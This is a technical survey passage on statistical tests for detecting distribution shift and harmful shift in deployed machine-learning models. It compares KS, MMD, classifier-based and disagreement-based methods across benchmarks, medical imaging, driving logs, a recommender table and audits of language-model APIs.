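The t-test in the table above pools a pointwise score over the batch. Its weak results are the evidence for Bar-Shalom and colleagues' view that such scores miss changes in a population. On ImageNet-O, the t-test on the classifier's top probability had an AUROC of 0.42 even with 1,000 images, while KS on the softmax outputs reached 0.98 with 50, so the outputs had changed. A t-test compares only averages, and the average confidence can stay the same while the shape of the distribution changes.

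In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) instead pooled pointwise scores with a KS test and got much better results. They computed 14 published scores for ResNet-50 and compared each batch with 1,000 clean reference images. With only three images per batch, the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.89 for photographs of new kinds of objects and 0.84 for ImageNet-R, which has drawings, cartoons and sculptures of known classes. These shifts are far larger than a five-degree rotation, so the choice of test does not entirely explain the improvement over the t-test.

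The best score depended on the shift, and a poor choice could do no better than chance, as one gradient-based score did on ImageNet-R (AUROC 0.50). Dadalto and colleagues therefore combine all 14 scores. They convert each score to a p-value using its rank among the reference scores, merge each image's p-values with Fisher's method, and apply the KS test to the merged values. With batches of three images, the combined test reached an AUROC of 0.94 on ImageNet-R and 0.96 on new objects, slightly above the best single score in each case. It separated shifted from unshifted batches perfectly when batches contained eight images, all of new objects.

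The 14 p-values for one image are far from independent, so Dadalto and colleagues adjust Fisher's method with a correction by Brown (1975), which rescales the reference distribution to match the mean and variance of the merged score. The correction affects only the calibration. The AUROCs stay the same because the merged score still ranks images in the same order.

### Two test sets for the same ten classes

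Simulated shifts have known causes and adjustable strengths, unlike real ones. CIFAR-10.1 is closer to a real case. Recht and colleagues collected about 2,000 new photographs as a second test set for CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Because classifiers were consistently less accurate on the new set, Recht and colleagues suspected a distribution shift, but their own classifier test did not find a significant difference.

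Liu and colleagues trained each test on 1,000 images from each set and ran it on another 1,031. Averaged over ten repetitions, the test with a learned kernel rejected P = Q at alpha = 0.05 in 74% of cases. The test using a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth rejected in 32%, and the test based on a trained classifier's accuracy in 45%. Each repetition used every image in CIFAR-10.1, so the rates reflect variation in how the images were divided and which CIFAR-10 images were sampled, but not the variation that would come from collecting new photographs.

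In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) instead used a frozen ResNet50, which they had trained on ImageNet without labels using a later version of SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. Their kernel is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, and they computed the p-value with a permutation test of 500 shuffles. They repeated the test on 100 random draws for each sample size. The last row of the table uses a ResNet50 trained with labels.

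| Features | 50 images from each set | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 15% | 33% | 70% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Trained with labels | 10% | 14% | 31% | 88% | 100% |

The contrastive features needed about 200 images to reach the rejection rate that the learned kernel had with 2,031. Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because their network was trained on all of ImageNet and the other tests used only the two small samples. In practice, though, an operator usually has a pretrained network, so the unequal comparison is the relevant one. A frozen network also leaves all the images for the test, since none are needed for training, and this probably helped the fixed kernels in the 2026 comparison by English and colleagues.

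CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so random draws of 1,000 overlap heavily and the 100 repetitions are not independent experiments. The rates for large samples therefore show only that this particular set of photographs differs from CIFAR-10. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also call the shift the likely main cause of the lower accuracy, but a test of P = Q on images cannot establish that.

They also corrected a small error in the algorithm published by Liu and colleagues, which computes the p-value as the share of shuffled results that are at least as large as the original, without counting the original itself. When there is no shift, the p-value can therefore be exactly zero, with a probability of about one divided by the number of shuffles. The error matters little with hundreds of shuffles and an alpha of 0.05, but it would matter under a strict Bonferroni correction.

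### Batches of three to twenty images

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested very small batches on ImageNet, with shifted images from ImageNet-O, iNaturalist (here, photographs of plants) or a strong adversarial attack. They introduced a variant of MMD for such batches, called clean calibration. An ordinary permutation test shuffles the batch together with the reference images, so the shifted images end up in both groups and make the threshold noisier. Clean calibration instead shuffles two sets of reference images, without the batch. The AUROCs below are for contrastive features.

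| Shifted images | Test | 3 images | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | MMD | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet-O | Clean calibration | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial | MMD | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial | Clean calibration | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| iNaturalist | MMD | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| iNaturalist | Clean calibration | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

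The scores on iNaturalist are high partly because its images are all plants. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that the images in an all-plant batch are unusually similar, while a random ImageNet batch mixes objects of all kinds. A batch of ten ordinary ImageNet dogs would probably also get a high score, so the result is weak evidence that the test recognises new species.

Neither test would give a usable alarm at the smallest sample sizes. With three images in each sample, the p-value of an ordinary permutation test cannot fall below 0.1. Clean calibration doesn't have this limit, because the batch's statistic can exceed every shuffled one. But there are only ten different shuffled values, and an unshifted batch can exceed all ten by luck. Clean calibration also does not have the exact guarantee of a permutation test, because the batch is not among the shuffled images. A larger reference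 sample would be the obvious remedy, but the procedure requires all the sets to be the same size.

*CADet* is named after a detector that works on single images. The detector makes many altered copies of an image and scores how similar the copies are to one another and to copies of held-out images. Guille-Escuret and colleagues moved to single images because they consider it unrealistic to expect a set of inputs to all come from the same distribution.

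Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) test groups of 100 images in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection*. They train a classifier on some of the classes in a data set and compute several scores for each image, such as the distance to its nearest training images in feature space. Then they measure the average distance between the score vectors within each of two groups. If the groups differ, this distance is smaller than it is when the same images are regrouped at random. The p-value is the share of 3,000 random regroupings with an average distance at least as small as that of the original groups.

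Jayawardana and colleagues compare a new group with each known class separately. This suits testing whether the group is a new class, because the operator can require it to differ from every known class, and then additional comparisons do not raise the rate of false discoveries. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and microscope images of 21 strains of bacteria, most comparisons gave significant differences, except where the two groups belonged to the same class or species. The results are presented as maps of p-values, without detection or false alarm rates, so we cannot compare this test with the others. The bacteria images are patches cut from whole slides, and patches from one slide are likely to resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the species, which could explain some of the differences. The lack of differences between strains of one species is some evidence against this explanation.

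### Why the rankings differ

The studies disagree on which features work best. Rabanser and colleagues got their best kernel-test results from an untrained autoencoder and their best results overall from softmax outputs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues did best with contrastive features. In the experiments of Bar-Shalom and colleagues, embeddings were better than softmax outputs for KS tests with 10 images and worse with 1,000.

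This is partly because the best layer depends on the shift. The table lists AUROCs from Bar-Shalom and colleagues for ResNet50 on three shifts, at batch sizes where the methods differ clearly.

| Shift | Images | KS, softmax | KS, embeddings | MMD, embeddings | Coverage detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O (new objects) | 20 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Weak adversarial change | 500 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
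| Zooming out to 90% | 500 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

New objects produce unusual embeddings, but the classifier still has to distribute its probability over the classes it knows, so much of the difference disappears in the softmax output. An adversarial change affects the output more than the embeddings, because the attacker computes it to move the output. Zooming out a little also affected the outputs much more than the embeddings. Rabanser and colleagues tested distortions and changes in the mix of known classes, but no new objects, and this choice of shifts favours softmax outputs. The AUROCs for individual shifts are noisy, however. The coverage detector's AUROC on the zoom shift fell from 0.81 at 50 images to 0.72 at 100, probably because there were few splits.

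The number of classes also affects how many images a test needs to detect a missing class. If one of 1,000 equally common classes disappears, the gap in its softmax output is only 0.001, and a KS test needs about 5 million images to detect it, compared with about 300 when one of ten classes disappears. Results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence of how well softmax outputs reveal a missing class on ImageNet.

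KS tests did better than MMD on softmax outputs in both studies, probably because most softmax outputs are close to zero. A KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect that an output's typical value has doubled from 0.00001 to 0.00002. A Gaussian kernel depends on the distance between whole output vectors, which such a change hardly affects. Embedding values are not crowded this close to zero, and MMD often matched or beat the KS tests on them.

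Bar-Shalom and colleagues also gave the KS tests 49,000 reference images but MMD at most 1,000, because of its computational cost. By the KS formula, cutting the reference sample from 49,000 to 1,000 raises the threshold by 0.5% for a batch of 10 but by 40% for a batch of 1,000. If MMD behaves similarly, the smaller sample does not explain its weak results on small batches, but it may well explain some of its deficit on large ones.

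Newer kernel tests could change the ranking for embeddings. Santoro and Panaretos compared their 2025 test, which also uses covariances in the kernel's feature space, with several strong competitors on synthetic data. They drew 100 points from each distribution in up to 1,500 dimensions, close to the 2,048 of a ResNet50 embedding. When the variance of five coordinates tripled, the two versions of their test detected the difference in 83% and 94% of trials at 1,500 dimensions, compared with 23% for the best competitor and 17% for MMD combined over several bandwidths. When the mean of two coordinates moved by one standard deviation, their test had no advantage, detecting the difference in 34% of trials compared with 35% for the combined MMD.

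This gain may not carry over to real embeddings, because the coordinates in these two simulations are independent and those of a network are not. The test also takes a lot of computation. The time for each shuffle grows with the cube of the total number of inputs, so doubling both samples multiplies it by eight, compared with four for MMD.

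## Tests on data from real use

A test that works on altered benchmark images may fail on data from a system in use. The studies below use data from an online shop, aerial surveys, test cars, hospitals and commercial language models. In some, the shift occurred naturally, while in others researchers added a known change to real records, because nobody knows exactly when a natural shift began or how large it was.

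### A recommender's table with injected drift

Pullu and colleagues used a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the live recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online shop. Each row describes a collection of products. They tested 11 of the table's columns rather than a neural network's features. The columns were three identifiers, the size of the collection, six measures of its similarity to a starting item, and a label.

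The table has no usable outcome column, so they created a label and injected the drift into it. Before the drift, the label is 1 if a collection has any visual similarity to its starting item, which is true of 22% of rows. The drift moves the label towards a rule based on similar text, which 45% of rows satisfy, and changes no other column. They sorted the rows by a hash of the collection's identifier, which scrambles their order, cut the table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows each, and started the drift in the 30th. Strong drift changes about 26% of the labels in a fully drifted bucket, and weak drift changes about 1.4%.

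Exact MMD compares every pair of rows, which is impossible at this scale. Random Fourier features avoid this by turning each row into a list of 200 random cosine waves of its values, chosen so that the dot product of two lists approximates the Gaussian kernel. MMD is then the squared distance between the two samples' average lists, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows. The sliced Wasserstein distance instead projects the rows onto random directions and averages how far one sample's values would have to move to match the other's. The table gives averages over four kinds of drift at both strengths.

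| Test | Unshifted buckets flagged | Drifted buckets flagged | Seconds per bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each column, with Bonferroni | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| KS on random directions | 100% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Exact MMD on 3,000 rows | 98.4% | 100% | 36.2 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 10.0% | 48.2% | 5.5 |
| MMD with random Fourier features | 3.2% | 40.2% | 2.7 |

MMD with random Fourier features flagged 80.4% of buckets with strong drift and 3.2% of buckets without drift. It flagged none of the buckets with weak drift.

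The KS tests flagged every bucket because of two identifier columns, with about 5.9 million and 183,000 distinct values. The gap between the reference and each bucket was about 0.20 on these columns and about 0.06 on the drifting label. With 10,000 reference rows, 20,000 rows per bucket and 11 columns, the threshold is only 0.021. Because the test reports the largest gap, its statistic reflected the identifiers and did not follow the drift.

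Having many distinct values can't cause this alone, since the KS threshold holds for any column if both samples are random draws from one distribution. The sampling is a more likely cause. The KS tests compared the first 10,000 rows of a separate reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and the first rows of a stored table are often a poor sample of its identifiers. Pullu and colleagues leave this question to a later experiment with matched samples or without the identifier columns. Based on the reported gaps, KS tests without those columns could detect the strong drift if the other columns match.

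MMD with random Fourier features also had an advantage because Pullu and colleagues fitted its threshold to the table's own unshifted buckets. They used the 99th percentile of the statistic over the 29 buckets before the drift. In the 26th bucket, collections were 19% larger on average and similarity measures were 11% to 13% lower, although it contained no injected change. Its statistic was about 20 times the average, so it largely set the threshold. It was also the only false positive in each scenario.

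The failure on weak drift is hard to interpret because the threshold is dozens of times higher than the statistic of a typical unshifted bucket. Weak drift raises the share of positive labels by 0.57 percentage points in a fully drifted bucket. That is about four standard errors with 100,000 reference rows, so a simple comparison of proportions would almost always detect it if the rows were independent random draws. But ordinary variation between buckets might hide a change that small.

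Pullu and colleagues checked their code by repeating three tests from Rabanser and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10: KS on raw pixels, KS on random projections, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every shift that combined distorted images with a missing class on MNIST, but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. Pullu and colleagues did not repeat the KS tests on softmax outputs, which had done best in the original study.

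### Aerial photographs from other collections

Almansour and Tonguz studied a natural shift between collections of aerial photographs. They trained three networks on RESISC45 and took shifted images from AID and UCMerced, which other researchers had assembled from different places. They kept only the scene types that the collections share. All tests used the features just before the classification layer, in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images.

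The tests generally detected the UCMerced images better with larger windows. With features from ResNet18, a small convolutional network, the Cramér–von Mises test detected most shifted windows even at 16 images. This test adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distribution functions. The Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, needed larger windows.

ResNet18 has 512 features at this layer, so a KS test with a Bonferroni correction would need a gap of about 0.56 between the cumulative distributions of some feature to detect a shift with 16 images, and about 0.28 with 64. Windows this small are enough only when a shift changes some features a lot, as a change of image collection can.

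The pointwise scores did much worse, with false positive rates between 83% and 88% at a true positive rate of 95%. But they were computed on single images, while each window contained many. The best pointwise score had an AUROC of 0.77 on single images. If that score is roughly normal with equal variance in both collections, averaging it over 16 independent images would raise the AUROC above 0.99. Much of the windows' advantage may therefore come from their size, so an operator who already computes a pointwise score could try averaging it first.

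### Test cars in different weeks and regions

Engineers who compare two versions of driving software on public roads need to know whether both versions were driven in the same traffic conditions. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for such differences using about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of another road user cutting in front of the test car. The shifts occurred naturally, and each comparison used a single software version.

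A transformer network turned each recording into 64 numbers, and a second network learned to tell which of two sets a recording came from. On held-out recordings, its accuracy was 53.3% for different weeks in one region and 66.5% for different regions in one week. When the two sets are equally large, the best possible accuracy is (1 + V)/2, where V is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of recordings. The accuracies therefore suggest that V is at least about 0.07 between weeks and 0.33 between regions.

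The required sample size depends strongly on the shift. By a binomial calculation at alpha = 0.05, detecting a classifier accuracy of 53.3% with 90% power takes about 2,000 held-out recordings, while detecting 66.5% takes fewer than 100. Training the classifier requires additional data, and Lu and colleagues found that small training sets noticeably weakened the comparison between weeks.

When the accuracy is only modestly above chance, Lu and colleagues look for the source of the shift. For each recording, they find the nearest neighbours among the 64-number codes and check whether too many of them come from one period. Comparing weeks, they found more cut-ins by large vehicles in one period, temporary roadworks that slowed the car, and more U-turns in the other period. An engineer can check these explanations against the test routes, which is harder to do with a p-value alone.

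The recordings come from long drives, so those from one drive share a road, a time of day and often the weather. If an experimenter splits the recordings at random into training and test data, the classifier can learn to recognise individual drives, and its accuracy will exceed 50% even when the two sets of drives being compared come from the same distribution. Keeping all recordings from one drive on the same side of the split avoids this.

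### Retinal photographs

Medical studies have measured detection rates more systematically. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients at several hospitals. The images were real, but the researchers created the shifts by choosing which patients or images entered the batch. They compared three tests: a classifier trained to separate the samples, MMD with a learned kernel, and KS tests on the outputs of a network that grades diabetic eye disease.

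The table gives the share of shifts detected at alpha = 0.05 after training on 1,000 images. Each batch contained only patients with other eye diseases, only images of merely adequate quality, or only women.

| Batch contains only | Test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Learned kernel | 11% | 26% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
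| Images of adequate quality | Classifier | 14% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| | Learned kernel | 8% | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | Classifier | 6% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| | Learned kernel | 8% | 9% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

The classifier detected the shift in patients' sex 79% of the time once it had 30,000 training images. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, so a classifier can detect a shift that no clinician would notice, given a very large sample. Detecting unreadable images, which were absent from the original data, took only 100 training images and about 50 test images.

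This ranking reverses the result of Liu and colleagues, whose learned kernel beat a classifier on simpler data. Koch and colleagues suspect the reason is that researchers know more about training classifiers than kernels. Their results suggest that the choice of network matters at least as much. Memory limits restricted the kernel test to a shallow network and images 96 pixels wide, while the classifier test used a deep network and images 512 pixels wide. With a similarly shallow network, the classifier test detected 18% of the quality shifts at 500 images, compared with 42% for the kernel test. Reducing only the image size lowered the classifier's detection rate much less.

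The KS tests needed no training on images from the new setting. They detected the patients with other eye diseases in every trial with 100 images, but they missed a batch of only Latin American patients. That group's large share of the training data helps to explain the miss. If a group makes up a share s of the original data, a batch drawn entirely from that group can differ from the original distribution by at most 1 − s in total variation. Latin American patients made up 69% of the training data, so the difference was at most 0.31. White patients made up 11%, so the difference could be as large as 0.89, and both trained tests detected that shift with only 100 training images.

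False alarms stayed near 5%, partly because each batch was drawn at random from a large pool and so seldom contained several images of one patient. A batch of consecutive images from a clinic would often contain several images of the same patient.

Javanbakhat and colleagues also compared real retinal photographs of 200 healthy eyes and 200 diseased ones. The groups were already known to differ, and the comparison did not involve change over time. The images that contributed most to the statistic showed clear signs of disease, while those that contributed least were ambiguous. Ranking images by their contribution could give a clinician a short list to inspect after an alarm.

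### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a natural shift with a known date, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. Their data were 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. They compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, leaving 30 days between the two. They ran MMD on 512 autoencoder features joined to the 14 outputs of a diagnostic classifier.

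The test detected the first wave and its end, with some delay. New patterns appeared in the lungs at the same time as patients with other illnesses stayed away, and the test cannot separate these two causes.

Kore and colleagues also injected shifts by replacing part of a batch with extra patients from one group. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even with 50% extra men. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once the batch had 40% extra men. The shift from COVID-19 was detectable with 500 images, so COVID-19 must have altered the images far more than a large change in the proportion of men.

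The test's sensitivity also varied by age group. With 4,000 images, it detected 5% extra patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% extra patients over 65. The younger group made up 6% of the original data and the older group 62%. If a group's original share is s, adding a share e of that group changes the distribution by at most e × (1 − s), so the same addition can have about 2.5 times as much effect for the younger group. The required additions differ by a factor of six, so the network's features for younger patients' X-rays are probably also more distinctive.

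For these injected changes in the patient mix, the classifier's outputs were nearly as sensitive as the outputs and autoencoder features together. When the images themselves were altered, the outputs were less sensitive than the classifier's inner features. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied 30 controlled changes, such as blur, noise and lower contrast, to real chest X-rays. With 200 images in each sample, MMD on 64 principal components of a classifier's inner features detected 97% of the shifts, compared with 52% for MMD on its five output scores. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar pattern on mammograms.

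### Language models behind an interface

A company that rents access to an openly published language model may compress it to save money, add a watermark or make a mistake in the settings. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. The user sends the same prompts to the service and to the published model, and tests whether the answers follow the same distribution. The test uses only the text of the answers, so it doesn't need the network's features.

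The test is MMD with a very simple kernel. For two answers to the same prompt, the kernel counts the positions at which they have the same token, the unit of text that a model produces. For one prompt, MMD² then works out as

MMD² = Σ_i Σ_t (p_i(t) − q_i(t))²

where p_i(t) and q_i(t) are the probabilities that the two models put token t at position i. The kernel therefore compares each position separately and ignores how the tokens depend on one another, much as separate KS tests ignore the correlation between features. Two models that differ only in how their tokens combine would look identical.

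The position-matching test needs few samples. A kernel that counts only identical answers can detect any difference in principle, but a small sample of long answers may contain no two alike. Gao and colleagues first measured power on known changes, using 25 prompts with 10 answers of up to 50 tokens each, at alpha = 0.05. Against compressed and watermarked models, the position-matching test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker against models stored in 16-bit precision, a mild form of compression. It also detected one short round of further training more than half the time, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

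"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" also tested 31 versions of four Meta Llama models offered by real services in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and each test cost less than a dollar. If all 31 had matched the published models, one or two false alarms would be expected at alpha = 0.05, so most of the 11 were probably real differences. Nobody introduced these differences for the experiment, and the test does not identify their cause. Some services were further from the published model than an entirely different model would have been.

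Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a rank test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes. For each prompt, they draw one answer from the service and about 100 from their own copy of the model. They score the answers using the copy's token probabilities and record where the service's answer ranks. If the models match, the ranks should be uniformly distributed. Because the test needs only one answer per prompt from the service, the auditor can spread the same number of queries over many more prompts. *DiFR* notes that both tests check only the distribution of answers. An auditor who also knows the service's random seed can check the output almost token by token, which makes it much harder for a dishonest provider to cheat.

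### What real data show that simulations do not

In a simulation, the unshifted batch is a random part of the same data set as the reference, so P = Q holds exactly. This is not true of batches from real use. Lu and colleagues applied their classifier to complete road logs of about 90,000 scenes a day and found detectable differences between nearby days with the same software. In such a system, a test with a large enough sample will reject P = Q on most days. It is more useful to ask whether today's batch differs from the reference by more than past ordinary batches did.

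An operator can answer this by scoring, say, 52 past weeks against the reference and raising an alarm only when a new week scores higher than all of them. Unlike a permutation test on single inputs, this accounts for ordinary variation and for correlation within a week. However, the p-value is coarse and can't fall below 1/53, and one odd week can raise the threshold, as the 26th bucket did at Trendyol. The operator should look into odd weeks before including them.

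Real tables also contain kinds of columns that no benchmark has. At Trendyol, 148 of the 158 numeric columns contained only zeros, including those for collection clicks, user counts and cart counts, which one would most want to monitor. A test on these columns would have detected no shift for as long as they stayed at zero.

The hospital system that Kore and colleagues studied produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so it would take about a month to collect a sample of the size at which their test detected a 40% addition of men. A smaller hospital would need much longer. A test on 500 images could be run sooner but would miss the change.

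A natural shift also happens only once. One pandemic gives one sequence of p-values, which is not enough to estimate how often the test would detect the next pandemic, so most of the detection rates above come from injected or selected shifts. This is less of a problem when testing language model services, because the auditor chooses the prompts and can draw new answers from the published model at any time, whereas a hospital cannot rescan the same patients on last year's scanner.

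## Whether a detected shift harms the model

Rejecting P = Q does not establish whether the model still works. With a million inputs in each sample, a KS test at alpha = 0.05 has about a 50% chance of detecting a gap of 0.002 between the two distribution functions. For a normally distributed feature, that gap corresponds to a shift in mean of about 1/200 of a standard deviation, which would harm few classifiers.

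Larger shifts can be harmless too. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. The network was about equally accurate at every angle they tried from −5 to 85 degrees. A batch of digits all rotated by 30 degrees clearly differs in distribution from the training data, but the network loses almost no accuracy on it.

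### The same gap with opposite effects

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas) simulates two overlapping classes of points in the plane. Both are normal with variance 1, one centred at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). The right-hand class makes up 25% of the original data, and the classifier is the best possible one for that mix. The table, calculated from this set-up, shows the effect of changing only the mix.

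| Share of the right-hand class | KS gap in the horizontal coordinate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 91% |
| 25% (original) | 0 | 87% |
| 40% | 0.10 | 83% |
| 75% | 0.34 | 74% |

A KS test needs about 180 inputs to have a 50% chance of detecting a change to either 10% or 40%. The gap is the same size in both cases, but one change raises accuracy by four points and the other lowers it by four.

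Sequential tests of exchangeability have the same weakness. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal test martingales on two slow drifts, using scores that depended on the true labels and so reflected the classifier's mistakes. The share rose from 10% to 45% in the harmless drift and from 50% to 85% in the harmful one. The martingales behaved similarly in both because they measure change relative to earlier inputs, not the error rate.

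### Small shifts in the wrong place

If the correct label for each input stays the same, accuracy can change by at most V, the total variation distance between P and Q. A shift with V = 0.02 therefore lowers accuracy by at most two points. This bound gives little reassurance in practice, because a test on features does not provide an upper limit on V. Adversarial changes can make V large while barely changing the pixel values. When Pullu and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, their two KS tests, on raw pixels and on random projections, detected none of these adversarial shifts with 1,000 images, and MMD detected 7%. Tests on the classifier's softmax outputs had done much better.

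An average can also hide harm to a small group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% for 5% of patients and doesn't change for the rest, overall accuracy falls by only two points.

### Labelling the most unusual inputs

Rabanser and colleagues judged the shift between MNIST's official training and test sets harmless. They reached the same conclusion about the shift between object photographs (COIL-100) taken over the two halves of the turntable's rotation. To judge whether a shift is harmful without labelling a whole batch, they reuse their domain classifier, the network trained to tell reference inputs from batch inputs. An expert labels only the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the batch. If the model's accuracy on these inputs is lower than on the original data by more than a limit the operator sets, the operator treats the shift as harmful.

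They report that this takes labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000.

However, the selected inputs are not a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them can be far from its accuracy on the whole batch. If the model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 50% of altered ones, and a tenth of the batch is altered, its accuracy on the whole batch is 90.5%. But if the domain classifier finds the altered inputs, the check will show about 50%. The check can also overestimate accuracy. When the right-hand class in the simulation grows to 75%, the most unusual inputs are those furthest to the right. The model classifies nearly all of these correctly, because its mistakes lie near the boundary between the classes. The check would therefore make this shift look harmless, although accuracy has fallen by 13 points.

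### Training classifiers to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues' test, the Detectron, needs no labels from the batch. It rests on the idea that the original data determine the right answers in some regions of the input space and leave them open in others. If several classifiers do equally well on the original data but disagree on the batch, the batch lies in a region where the model's answers are unreliable. The test works as follows:

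1. Copy the deployed classifier and continue training it on the original labelled data. At the same time, train it to give any answer except the deployed model's on the batch.
2. Give each of the N batch inputs a weight of 1/(N + 1). The whole batch then counts for less than one training example, so it does not pay to get an original example wrong in order to disagree more.
3. Stop training if accuracy on held-out original data drops by more than 5%.
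4. Remove the batch inputs on which the copy now disagrees with the deployed model, and train another copy on the rest. Train up to five copies.
5. Compute the share of the batch on which any copy disagreed.
6. Repeat the procedure on 100 held-out samples of the same size from the original distribution, and report a shift if the batch's share exceeds the 95th percentile of theirs.

A variant averages the predictions of the deployed model and all the copies, then uses a KS test to compare the entropies of these averages on the batch with those on held-out data.

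The three natural shifts in the experiments were CIFAR-10.1, tissue images from a hospital outside the training data (Camelyon17), and heart patients' records from other countries. The deployed classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 93% to 81% on the tissue images. On the heart records, the AUROC of a decision-tree model fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The table gives the share of 100 batches in which each test detected the shift at alpha = 0.05. "Ensemble" is a KS test on the entropy of several classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

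| Shift | Inputs in batch | KS on softmax | Learned kernel | Ensemble | Detectron (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 24% | 33% | 35% |
| | 50 | 12% | 5% | 68% | 92% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 16% | 42% | 14% | 97% |
| | 50 | 87% | 69% | 82% | 100% |
| Heart records | 10 | 13% | 9% | 13% | 45% |
| | 50 | 46% | 27% | 64% | 100% |

These detection rates are high for such small batches, though an ordinary ensemble did almost as well on ten images from CIFAR-10.1. The rates are weaker evidence that the Detectron separates harmful shifts from harmless ones, because all three shifts were harmful. The threshold is also set using unshifted samples, so it controls the false alarm rate when the data haven't shifted, but not when they have shifted harmlessly.

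The test fails if the model is too simple for its task. If the true boundary between two classes is curved and every classifier in the family draws a straight line, the copies may all agree on a batch they all misclassify. Large networks, given enough training, learn to disagree on every input, shifted or not, so Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when copies disagree on about half of an unshifted sample. Calibration takes up to 500 training runs for each batch size, but these start from the deployed model's weights, and the operator can do them before deployment.

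### Tracking the error rate when some labels arrive

Some operators eventually get the correct labels, perhaps for only a few inputs. They can then use Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tests the error rate directly. The null hypothesis is that the model's error on new data exceeds its error on the original data by no more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the original error from labelled held-out data. As new labels arrive, the operator updates a lower confidence bound on the new error, which remains valid however often anyone checks it, and raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

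The size of the held-out sample limits what this test can find. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the upper bound in the simulation was about 2.5 points above the measured error. Adding the tolerance of five points means that the error must rise by about 7.5 points before the test can reliably detect the shift. The test will usually miss a six-point increase, however many labels arrive, even though that increase exceeds the tolerance. Larger increases are quicker to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay depends inversely on the increase in the average loss.

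Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether several distortions of MNIST digits raised a model's error by ten points. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently did so, although to a person this is arguably the mildest change. They also tested a CIFAR-10 model that returns a set of possible labels, built to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Of the three levels of fog they added to the images, only the heaviest consistently lowered this rate by more than five points. Fog did less harm when they built the sets to contain the right label 95% of the time, which makes the sets larger. Whether a shift is harmful can therefore depend on how the model is used.

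If the distribution keeps changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it detects late shifts slowly. For example, if a model works normally for 10,000 inputs and its error then rises by ten points, the average exceeds a tolerance of five points only after another 10,000 inputs.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by having a second model label the rest of the inputs. It first estimates the error rate from these synthetic labels. It then corrects the estimate by adding the average difference between the error under true labels and the error under synthetic labels, measured on the inputs that have both. Suppose the synthetic labels give an error rate of 18% on the inputs without true labels. On the inputs with both, the synthetic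 labels give 20% and the true labels give 25%. The estimate is then 18 + (25 − 20) = 23%. It is unbiased even if the second model is poor, because that model's mistakes affect both groups equally on average and cancel out.

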